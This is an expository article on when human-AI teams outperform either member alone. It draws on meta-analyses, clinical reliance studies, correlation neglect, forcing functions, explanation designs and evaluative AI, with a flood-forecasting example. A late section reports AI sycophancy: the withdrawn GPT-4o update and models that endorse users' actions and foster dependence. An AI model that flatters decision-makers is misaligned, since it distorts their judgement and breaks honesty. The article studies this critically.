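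The last column assumes that the hydrologist uses the AI's advice perfectly. In the bottom row, she is never right when the AI is wrong, so the best she can do is copy the AI's answer. To predict whether a pair will do better than either member alone, an organisation therefore needs to know which cases each one gets wrong, as well as how accurate each is overall.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons why people and AI fail on different cases. The first is information asymmetry, where one has information the other lacks. For example, a radiologist can talk to the patient, while an AI that reads X-rays has only the images. The second is capability asymmetry, where both have the same information but process it differently. People can learn a task from a few examples, while an AI can detect variations in data too small for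 a person to notice.

Hemmer and colleagues also distinguish a team's potential for complementarity from the effect it achieves. In the row for independent errors, the potential is 14 points above the AI, and the team achieves 2.2 of them. Some of the potential comes from choosing the better of the two answers in each case. More is available only when the answers can be combined into one that is better than either. If a person values a house at £300,000 and an AI at £360,000, and it sells for £330,000, the average of their estimates is more accurate than either. Yes-or-no questions offer much less room for this.

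The researchers tested the two sources in separate experiments. In one, an AI estimated property prices from a table of data, and some people also had a photograph of the house. The other used image classification and two AI models, one of which differed more from people in ability. Both asymmetries, in information and in ability, increased the potential and the realised effect, and led to teams that beat both the person and the AI working alone.

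### What the experiments found

Teams that beat both the person and the AI alone are the exception. In their meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They registered their plan in advance, which limits the scope for choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

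To combine results from tasks as different as reading scans and spotting fake reviews, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive figure means that the team did better. The teams scored 0.64 against people alone, a medium to large gain, but −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) against the better of the person and the AI. On average, an organisation interested only in the outcomes these experiments measured would have done better to use whichever of the person and the AI did better alone.

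The results varied widely around that average. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better (0.19). Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the difference arises because creative work mixes parts that need a person's insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. These averaged a gain of 0.22, but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion.

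Relative ability had the strongest effect of the factors the researchers examined. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the team beat both (0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (−0.54). Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues show this pattern. Both used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the team 69 per cent. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent.

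Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. That is plausible, but some of the pattern could arise without it. Suppose people lean towards their own answers, so that r is 0.5 and s is 0.8 whatever the task. With independent errors, a 70 per cent person advised by an 80 per cent AI reaches 79.2 per cent, slightly worse than the AI alone. An 80 per cent person advised by a 70 per cent AI reaches 82.2 per cent, better than either alone. People judge the advice equally well in both cases, but leaning towards their own answers reduces accuracy less when they are more accurate than the AI.

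The evidence has other limits. Researchers chose these tasks for experiments, and workplaces may set up their teams differently. The review also excluded tasks that either the person or the AI couldn't do alone. Publication bias is less of a worry than usual, since journals would be more likely to favour studies in which the team succeeded. The most obvious limit is the evidence's age, since the search ended in June 2023 and most of the systems were conventional classifiers rather than generative AI.

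### Does generative AI change the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they built AI agents that search for papers, screen them, extract the figures and update the analysis as new work appears. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

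The second figure rests on 171 comparisons because fewer than one in ten measured the AI alone, a remarkable gap in research meant largely to find out whether people and AI should work together. The experiments that included the AI alone may also differ from the rest, so subtracting one average from the other could mislead. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teams are getting worse, since the intervals overlap and the tasks are different.

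As before, the gain over unaided people was larger when the AI was stronger than the person. The AI's lead over people came mostly from decision tasks, and the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. Teams that divided the work, such as by assigning the person and the AI different sub-tasks, did better on both measures. This supports the 2024 suggestion with more data, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

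They also found larger gains over unaided people when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 review. One possible reason for the mixed results is that people need to learn when to trust an explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the original 74 papers, found that explanations were associated with complementarity when participants were also told whether their answers were right, and with losses when they weren't. Most of the experiments had given no such feedback. If people do need to learn when to trust explanations, the average results partly reflect inexperience, and a team that works together for a year with good feedback might do better. However, the reanalysis compares different studies, so an experiment that varies the feedback is needed to establish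 the cause.

The 2026 figures call for caution for two more reasons. First, the analysis accepts only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments must have used models weaker than today's. A stronger AI would probably widen the gain over unaided people and make complementarity harder to reach, as in the worked example. Second, AI agents reviewed the papers for the analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a second agent, built on a different family of models, check more, but they acknowledge that different models can make the same mistakes.

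### Conditions for complementarity, and seven clinical studies

The averages give an organisation reason to be sceptical, but they don't show which teams will succeed. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive conditions that anyone can check by counting. For each case, they record whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right, which gives eight possible patterns.

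Suppose first that the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI agree. Complementarity then occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- **Human Correction:** when the person overrides the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right.
- **Algorithmic Correction:** when the person gives up an answer for the AI's, the person's answer was wrong more often than right.

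The team beats the AI if the first condition holds and beats the person if the second does. In the hydrologist's case, Human Correction requires 0.14s to be greater than 0.24 × (1 − r), as found earlier. If the AI is more accurate than the person, only Human Correction needs checking, because a team that beats the AI will also beat the person.

People sometimes change an answer that the AI agrees with. The general rule therefore counts how often such a change makes a right answer wrong, and subtracts how often it makes a wrong answer right. In each of the two conditions, the net number of errors corrected must be greater than that difference.

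Complementarity differs from appropriate reliance, which Campagner and colleagues define as accepting most good advice and rejecting most bad advice. A hydrologist working with the 95 per cent accurate AI could accept 90 per cent of its good advice and reject 70 per cent of its bad advice, but the team's accuracy would be only 94.6 per cent, slightly below that of the AI alone.

The researchers applied their conditions to seven datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the others. Readers can also use the published counts to calculate r, the share of useful corrections accepted, and s, the share of correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong.

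| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | r | s | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% | No |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% | No |
| Bleeding risk, by endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% | No |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% | Yes |
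| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% | Yes |

All seven teams beat the unaided clinicians, but only three also beat the AI. Those were the three whose unaided clinicians were more accurate than the AI, as the 2024 meta-analysis would predict.

Human Correction failed in these four studies because clinicians rejected most of the AI's good advice. When the AI was wrong, they kept at least 85 per cent of their correct answers. On the knee scans, they overrode the AI correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest nearly the opposite. These clinicians needed to accept the AI's advice more often, and a design that encouraged them to resist it would probably have made the results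 worse.

Clinicians accepted about a third of the AI's useful corrections in both the colitis and small-bowel studies. They kept more of their correct answers in the small-bowel study, yet that study failed to show complementarity. The main difference was that the AI was better than the clinicians at judging the small bowel and worse at judging colitis. This fits the arithmetical explanation, based on relative ability, better than the idea that complementarity depends on skill at judging advice.

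Some of the success may also have come from looking at each case twice. In the colitis study, the final decisions included 70 more right answers than the clinicians' first ones. Of these, 37 came from cases in which the clinician's first answer and the AI's were both right or both wrong, so following the AI could not account for them. A study that gives people a second look only when they have AI should include a comparison group that gets a second look without it.

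In all seven studies, clinicians received a judgement on an image, a video or a heart trace. A physician who discusses a whole case with a language model can ask it questions, give it new facts and pick up its mistakes, so r and s may be quite different. Nor can a hospital treat the average from the pooled results for generative AI as a forecast for its own staff, because those results cover fields as different as education, programming and medicine, and they vary too much between experiments.

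### Shared information and double counting

Shared information can harm a team even when both members are competent. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show how with a medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. When the doctor flags a patient before anyone consults the AI, the probability of disease is about 6.5 per cent. If the AI then flags the patient too, using separate evidence, the probability rises to about 83 per cent.

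Suppose the AI has only repeated the doctor's reading of the same X-ray. Its flag adds no information, so the probability is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who treats the flag as independent confirmation will put the probability at 83 per cent and may start a treatment that the patient almost certainly doesn't need. Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect. Experiments have found it in financial decisions and other settings where people combine several sources.

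The model is about estimating a quantity, such as tomorrow's river level, from a large number of small, equally reliable clues. The person and the AI have each seen some of the clues, and each makes an estimate by averaging the ones they have seen. λ (lambda) measures the overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. When λ is 0, all of the AI's clues are new to the person, and when it is 1, none are.

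The effect of the AI's advice on accuracy is the value of its new information minus the loss from using that information badly. Someone who perfectly combines the AI's estimate with her own, allowing for how much they rely on the same clues, loses nothing this way. She can always be at least as accurate as full automation, however good the AI becomes, and more accurate if she has any information the AI lacks.

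Someone who neglects the correlation counts the shared clues twice. Whether the advice still helps her depends on the overlap, λ, and on the AI's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. If λ is below one half, the advice helps even when the AI is imprecise. If λ is above one half, an imprecise AI makes her judgement worse, because she counts old information twice and gets little new information. In either case, the AI alone outperforms the team once it is precise enough. If λ is very high, the team is never best, and the work should pass directly from the person to the AI when the AI becomes better than the person.

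Suppose the person's own information is as precise as the general background knowledge that anybody would start from. The model's formulas then give these results, with the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's:

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | Below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.11 | Above 1.11 |
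| 0.85 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

At an overlap of two thirds, the team is the best choice only when the AI is roughly as good as the person. Even at equal precision, double-counting loses most of the possible benefit. The person's average squared error is 0.50 alone, 0.48 with the AI if she double-counts, and 0.45 if she combines the estimates perfectly.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work and changes little from one model to the next. A new model that draws more clues from the same sources picks up new and redundant ones in about the same proportions as earlier models did. On this view, a town gains more from connecting its forecasting system to a sensor inside the levee than from buying a better model trained on the same river gauges. The team could also train the system to predict what the hydrologist tends to miss.

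They also conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. This is too strong, even within their own model. The sources the AI can reach limit its precision, and if enough of the important clues are out of reach, that limit may be below the point at which automation wins. The opposite result, that perfect integration rules automation out, also needs a qualification, because the model leaves out the reallocation benefit that Fügener and colleagues include. That benefit could outweigh the person's contribution if the person adds only a fraction of a point.

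The model explains how accurate advice can make an expert worse, and Amin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions lowered the quality of radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances. But they have not yet measured λ in any real field, and correlation neglect is only one way to misuse advice. For example, the clinicians who ignored most of the AI's corrections made a different mistake.

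### What "team" studies compare

Evidence about a particular team has to come from studies of similar teams, which are hard to identify from titles and abstracts. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, collected 419 papers on human-AI teaming and related work and read 86 in full. From their titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 had looked like core evidence, meaning direct observations of an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After reading the full papers, the researchers removed 36 of the 74 from that group. Some were theory or background, and others did not make clear who had worked with whom.

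The audit classified 27 of the papers as studies of one person with one AI, and 23 as studies of several people working together as peers around an AI. About half of the one-person studies still reported their results in terms such as "team performance" or "coordination". The colorectal study in the clinical table, for example, is good evidence of how an endoscopist uses AI advice but little evidence of how a ward would, because the endoscopists did not have to coordinate with anyone. Another paper in the audit did observe coordination, in simulated intensive-care teams of four physicians and nurses with an AI agent.

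Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This matters in a crisis room because, if everyone sees the same forecast before speaking, five officials who agree may all be repeating it. Treating their views as five independent opinions would be correlation neglect on a larger scale.

Shi and colleagues chose papers that were likely to cause confusion, so their proportions do not describe the whole field. Their coders often disagreed about how to classify an arrangement, and a lead researcher settled the final labels. They also had two leading language models each classify the papers twice from titles, abstracts and similar details. All four runs agreed on whether 53 of the papers were core evidence, but on 17 of those they differed from the researchers who had read the full text. The agents behind the 2026 meta-analysis do read full papers before including them, but agreement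 between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

### Running the test

An organisation will usually have to test its own team itself. The simplest way is to take past cases that have known outcomes and that the AI has not trained on, and record the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision for each. The eight patterns then show whether the team beats both the person and the AI alone. If it doesn't, they show whether people are accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, which need different remedies.

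Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's can change how they use its advice. If staff will normally see the AI's answer straight away, it is better to choose at random who judges each case with the AI and who judges it without.

Small trials are unlikely to settle the question. In the worked example, the successful team beat the AI by 2.2 points. The hydrologist would need about 1,900 independent cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual significance level. A pilot with fifty cases can reveal little except a very large loss or gain. The organisation also has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, since a team that beat the old AI may fall behind the new one even if everyone works the same way as before.

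Accuracy may be the wrong score when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that in 1,000 forecasts an AI misses 10 floods and raises 190 false alarms, while the team misses 4 and raises 202. The AI is more accurate, at 80 per cent against 79.4. But if a missed flood is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the AI's errors are as bad as 390 false alarms and the team's are as bad as 282. The council should decide on that ratio before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose one that favours the arrangement it already prefers.

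Street forecasts suit this kind of test, but evacuation orders are too rare and too hard to score afterwards. The town can test the forecast an order is based on, and it can run drills to see whether the mayor notices a faulty gauge or an omitted nursing home. Drills can't measure how well she weighs lives against disruption, so the case for leaving that judgement to her can't rest on complementarity.

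## Designing how the AI gives its input

When a team does worse than its AI, changing when and how the AI gives its input can sometimes help, even if neither the person nor the AI becomes more accurate. But many designs that stop people accepting bad advice also stop them accepting good advice. In the hydrologist's case, they raise s, the share of her own correct answers that she keeps, and lower r, the share of the AI's useful corrections that she accepts. Whether such a design is worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong and how harmful each kind of error is.

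### Who commits first

A team first has to decide whether the person should form a view before seeing the AI's. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier studies of both orders. People who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, but they tend to anchor on it, adjusting too little from that answer. People who answer first accept fewer of the AI's mistakes. However, radiologists who answered first made little use of advice from an AI more accurate than they were. In all seven clinical datasets in the last section, clinicians answered first, and in four of them they fell short of the AI because they rejected so much of its good advice.

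In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they use advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to wait 30 seconds, click a button, or give their own answer, which they could then revise.

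When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 per cent of the time under the forcing designs. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient on these questions from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. Across all questions, forcing made no difference to accuracy (57 per cent against 56), which implies that people made slightly less use of the AI when it was right. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from them.

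Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations.

Having people answer first makes most sense when the AI is often wrong or the person knows things it does not. Schrills and Franke (2026) give an example from emergency care in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*. An algorithm uses health data to predict the resources a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need more. Their model is conceptual and they have not yet validated it, but the example suggests asking people for facts before asking for an answer. The mayor could enter the closed road and the tunnel under the levee before the system makes its forecast. She might also find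 it easier to change her mind than if she had already committed to an answer, but this needs testing.

### What explanations do

The most common form of advice is a single recommendation with an explanation. Designers hoped that people would read the explanation and reject the recommendation when the reasoning was faulty. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) with 1,626 online workers, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that a person and the AI together had a chance of doing better than either alone.

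On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, which raised accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. Explanations written by a human expert did no better, so the quality of the AI's explanations was probably not the main problem.

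The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people when the AI explained itself, but those gains may not mean that people understood the explanations. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their scores.

Explanations seem to help people spot an AI's errors when they make its answers easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than working it out. A link from a flood forecast to the gauge reading behind it might save a lot of effort, while highlighting words in a beer review saves hardly any because the reader still has to read the review.

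Recent work with language models supports giving people evidence they can check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants judged claims with an AI's prediction, an explanation and the source documents side by side. About two thirds of them opened all the documents. Participants evaluated the AI's output successfully whichever explanation they saw, and relied on that output less when they used the evidence. This difference may partly arise because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to open the documents. A related fact-checking study, *Show me the evidence* (2026), left out information about each source's credibility to limit the effects of familiarity and bias. A crisis team would need that information, because a gauge reading should count for more than a rumour on social media.

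Language models also write explanations that people like. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants compared a language model's explanations of why a review might be fake with simple word highlighting. They preferred the model's explanations for trust, persuasiveness and decision support, with average ratings more than one standard deviation above neutral. But the study measured only opinions and did not test whether people made better decisions. Buçinca and colleagues had found that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that a language model gives advice equally fluently on every subject, so users who can't check the advice have little way of knowing where the model is weak. A team that chooses an explanation style by asking users which they prefer may therefore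 choose the most persuasive one, whether or not it improves decisions.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

In response to these problems, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Such a system gives evidence for and against each possibility the person is considering, instead of recommending an answer.

Le and colleagues built one using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a piece of evidence x and a hypothesis h, it is:

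weight = log [ P(x if h is true) ÷ P(x if h is false) ]

Suppose engineers have found water seeping out at the foot of the levee before 60 per cent of breaches, but in only 15 per cent of floods without a breach. Seepage is then four times as likely if the levee is about to fail, so it has a positive weight and counts in favour of a breach. If a falling river is half as likely before a breach as otherwise, its weight is negative. Because the weights are logarithms, adding them multiplies the ratios, and the two pieces of evidence together double the odds of a breach (4 × ½ = 2). A person can also discount evidence she knows is irrelevant. However, adding the weights assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The software would therefore treat two gauges on the same stretch of river as separate evidence, which is correlation neglect.

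Le and colleagues tested the system on 302 online participants, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for half the houses. The last column gives the Brier score, the squared gap between people's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower is better.

| What people saw | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a right one | Brier score |
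|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Only the evidence for it, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against all three price bands | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People made the best decisions when they saw evidence on every option, and they took no longer. Showing them only the evidence for a hidden prediction worked badly, because they couldn't tell what the evidence was supposed to support and often ignored it. Evaluative AI did not protect people from misleading evidence. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price band, and all the participants chose it.

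*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) did not replicate the gain in accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those with AI help used GPT-4 outputs selected to be right 70 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who received recommendations, people who explored evidence without a recommendation and people who had no AI. Exploring evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

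What differed was how much evidence people required before saying yes. Signal detection theory separates this threshold, c, from people's ability to tell true cases from false ones, d′. If H is the share of true cases that a person accepts, F is the share of false cases they accept, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve, then:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Suppose two inspectors each examine 100 weak sections of levee and 100 sound ones. The first flags 80 of the weak sections and 20 of the sound ones. The second flags 90 of the weak sections and 34 of the sound ones. Both have a d′ of about 1.7, and their overall accuracy is similar, at 80 and 78 per cent. But c is 0 for the first inspector and about −0.43 for the second, who misses fewer weak sections and raises more false alarms.

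In the experiment, recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with having no AI, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and an organisation that measures only accuracy would miss it. It is less clear whether the shift did any harm. Unaided participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a threshold of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. For weak levees, where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, a lower threshold may well be better.

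Evaluative AI is therefore promising but not established. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several models exchange arguments about the competing hypotheses, using formal rules that let people contest each step. It is a position paper, so whether this would help people decide still needs to be tested.

### Several options, or a critique of a plan

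Listing several options makes people consider alternatives, but it can also make them less likely to follow good advice. When Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's two leading answers instead of one, people did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. They then explained the second answer only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer doesn't tell people which one is right.

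Language models now often produce a plan and carry it out, which gives people more to examine than a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced both a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both may have been worse than doing one. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their preference again did not match what worked best.

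Alternatively, the person can make the plan and the AI can criticise it. If the mayor intends to send buses along the east road until three in the morning, the system can warn her that its forecast shows that road flooding at half past one. This keeps her local knowledge in the plan and gives her no AI plan to anchor on. But a critique starts from her framing of the problem. If she has not thought of moving people to upper floors, a system that only checks her bus routes will not suggest it, so she should also ask for options she has left out.

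### Showing uncertainty and missing data

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence turn out to be right. Bansal and colleagues used an accurate classifier for reviews, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, so the researchers had to correct them using separate data. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, warn that people may treat a confidence score or a fluent answer as reliable evidence that the AI is right. A town can check its forecasting system by counting how often floods followed when the system gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of flooding.

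Missing data needs more prominence than most designers give it. In the meal experiment, the AI made mistakes because it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen that the bread or rice was missing. But only 8 per cent of those who saw the advice immediately chose the right ingredient, compared with 49 per cent of people who had only the photograph. People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out, so the flood system should state the gap and its consequence: the levee sensor has sent no reading since two o'clock, and the forecast assumes that the levee holds.

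The system should also state where the uncertainty comes from, because the source affects how people should respond. More data can narrow a rainfall forecast, while doubt about the levee calls for sending an engineer. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, likewise recommend that systems give reasons for low confidence, so that people know when to look more closely.

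### When to stay silent or hand over

An AI can also handle the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to people. Its confidence can be a good guide to which cases it will get right. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two sets of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and only one was among the 25 reviews on which it was most confident.

If the AI kept the half of the reviews it was most confident about and people judged the rest alone, people would have to get more than 18 of their 25 reviews (72 per cent) right to beat the AI's overall score. They would need about 82 per cent to match the 89 per cent that people reached on the beer reviews when shown the AI's answer and confidence. Unaided people averaged 82 per cent across all the beer reviews, but they may do worse on the ones the AI finds hard. They would have only half as many reviews to read, but a handover based on confidence would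 still miss the AI's confident mistakes.

People learn to ignore a system that speaks too often. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing people to stop and think can make automation bias worse, and cites "alert fatigue" among physicians. During a flood, the mayor doesn't need an hourly message that nothing has changed. The system should interrupt her when the forecast crosses her threshold, when an important data source fails, or when her plan conflicts with new information. When it is silent, she also needs to know whether the river is quiet or a sensor has failed, so a small display should show when the last readings arrived.

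### Reasoning, memory and attention

Most of these experiments study one person making a single decision at a screen, whereas Gonzalez and colleagues consider how a whole team works over time. Their framework, published in *PNAS Nexus*, draws on research into collective intelligence and divides a team's work into reasoning, memory and attention. Co-author Anita Williams Woolley says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* that AI should expand what people can notice, remember and reason through, while people supply context, judgement and accountability.

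For reasoning, the AI identifies assumptions, tracks trade-offs and acts as a devil's advocate, while people set the goals and approve important decisions. Memory includes transactive memory, psychologists' term for a shared understanding of who knows what. An AI could find the record of a town's last evacuation and tell the mayor which engineer inspected the levee, but people have to check that the record is accurate and current. For attention, the AI monitors every gauge and sorts the alerts, while people interpret unfamiliar signals and decide what deserves the team's time. People also design how these functions work together, including who may override whom and when a disagreement goes to someone senior.

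The framework is most useful for showing what a design has left out. For example, a town might spend months on the wording of its forecasts but have no record of why the last evacuation started late. The framework is weaker as evidence that human-AI teams succeed. The paper reports no new data, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the existing evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes. They say that clinical teams outperform both people and AI alone when clinicians learn to question the AI, but the study they cite tested how patients evaluate consultations. They also name classification and diagnosis as promising areas for teams, whereas the 2024 meta-analysis found performance losses on average when people chose from fixed options.

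### How the model behaves as an adviser

A designer can fix the layout of a forecast screen in advance, but a language model may recommend, list options, argue the other side or ask a question, depending partly on how its developer trained it. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of individual replies. Chen and colleagues argue that this can reward the wrong behaviour, because a reply people prefer in the moment may increase their over-reliance later. They add that admitting uncertainty or asking for clarification may please people less but lead to better work. They would instead judge a model over a whole series of exchanges, by what it and the person achieve together. Their argument came out of a workshop with 70 researchers and remains a proposal.

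Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is the clearest example. An adviser that agrees with the mayor's first idea makes her more confident without improving her judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid flattery in their published rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users or change factual answers to please them, and to express uncertainty when it matters. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, says more about independent thinking. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and avoid encouraging reliance that people would not endorse on reflection.

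Models do not always behave as their developers specify. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had become too agreeable, although the company's Model Spec already prohibited flattery. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, the mechanism Chen and colleagues describe. Later that year, Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In their experiments, flattering replies made people more certain that they were in the right, and people rated those replies more highly. The research concerned personal conflicts, and developers have since replaced many of the models.

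An organisation can easily test whether its model's estimates shift with the decision-maker's views. Staff give the model the same flood data twice, adding once that the mayor is inclined to wait and once that she is inclined to evacuate. The estimated probability of flooding should be the same both times.

An AI that disagrees with people can also lose their trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a trade-off between winning trust by matching people's judgements and improving results by being strong where people are weak. No single model can do both fully, so the researchers switch between specialist models depending on the situation. They report that this method gave the best team performance. However, trust earned through agreement is dangerous if people carry it over to cases where the AI is wrong.

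An AI should show more restraint on choices between values than on questions of fact. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), people judged moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, then read a language model's arguments against their view. In one dilemma, those less confident in their first judgement were more likely to reverse it. This may be reasonable, since a good argument should move people who are unsure. But an official facing a grave decision is likely to be unsure, and if a model can argue fluently for either side, the side it argues could determine the decision.

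The AI can help the mayor with a value choice by working out what each answer implies, so that she knows which judgement she has to make. With a 12 per cent chance of flooding, it can tell her that evacuating makes sense if she considers a flooded, occupied district more than about eight times (1 ÷ 0.12) as bad as a needless evacuation. It should state its assumptions, for example that the evacuation would finish before the water arrived.

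### Does withholding a verdict waste a better AI?

If an AI is more accurate than the person, hiding its answer seems unreasonable. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* questions why anyone would involve a person at all then, unless ethics or the law requires it.

The house-price experiment partly supports this objection. Showing people evidence on all three price bands, instead of a recommendation, reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points but increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. This was worthwhile overall because the model was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the gains and losses would cancel out at about 76 per cent accuracy. Above that, the recommendation would produce more right answers. This estimate favours evaluative AI because it assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose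 the right band from the remaining two.

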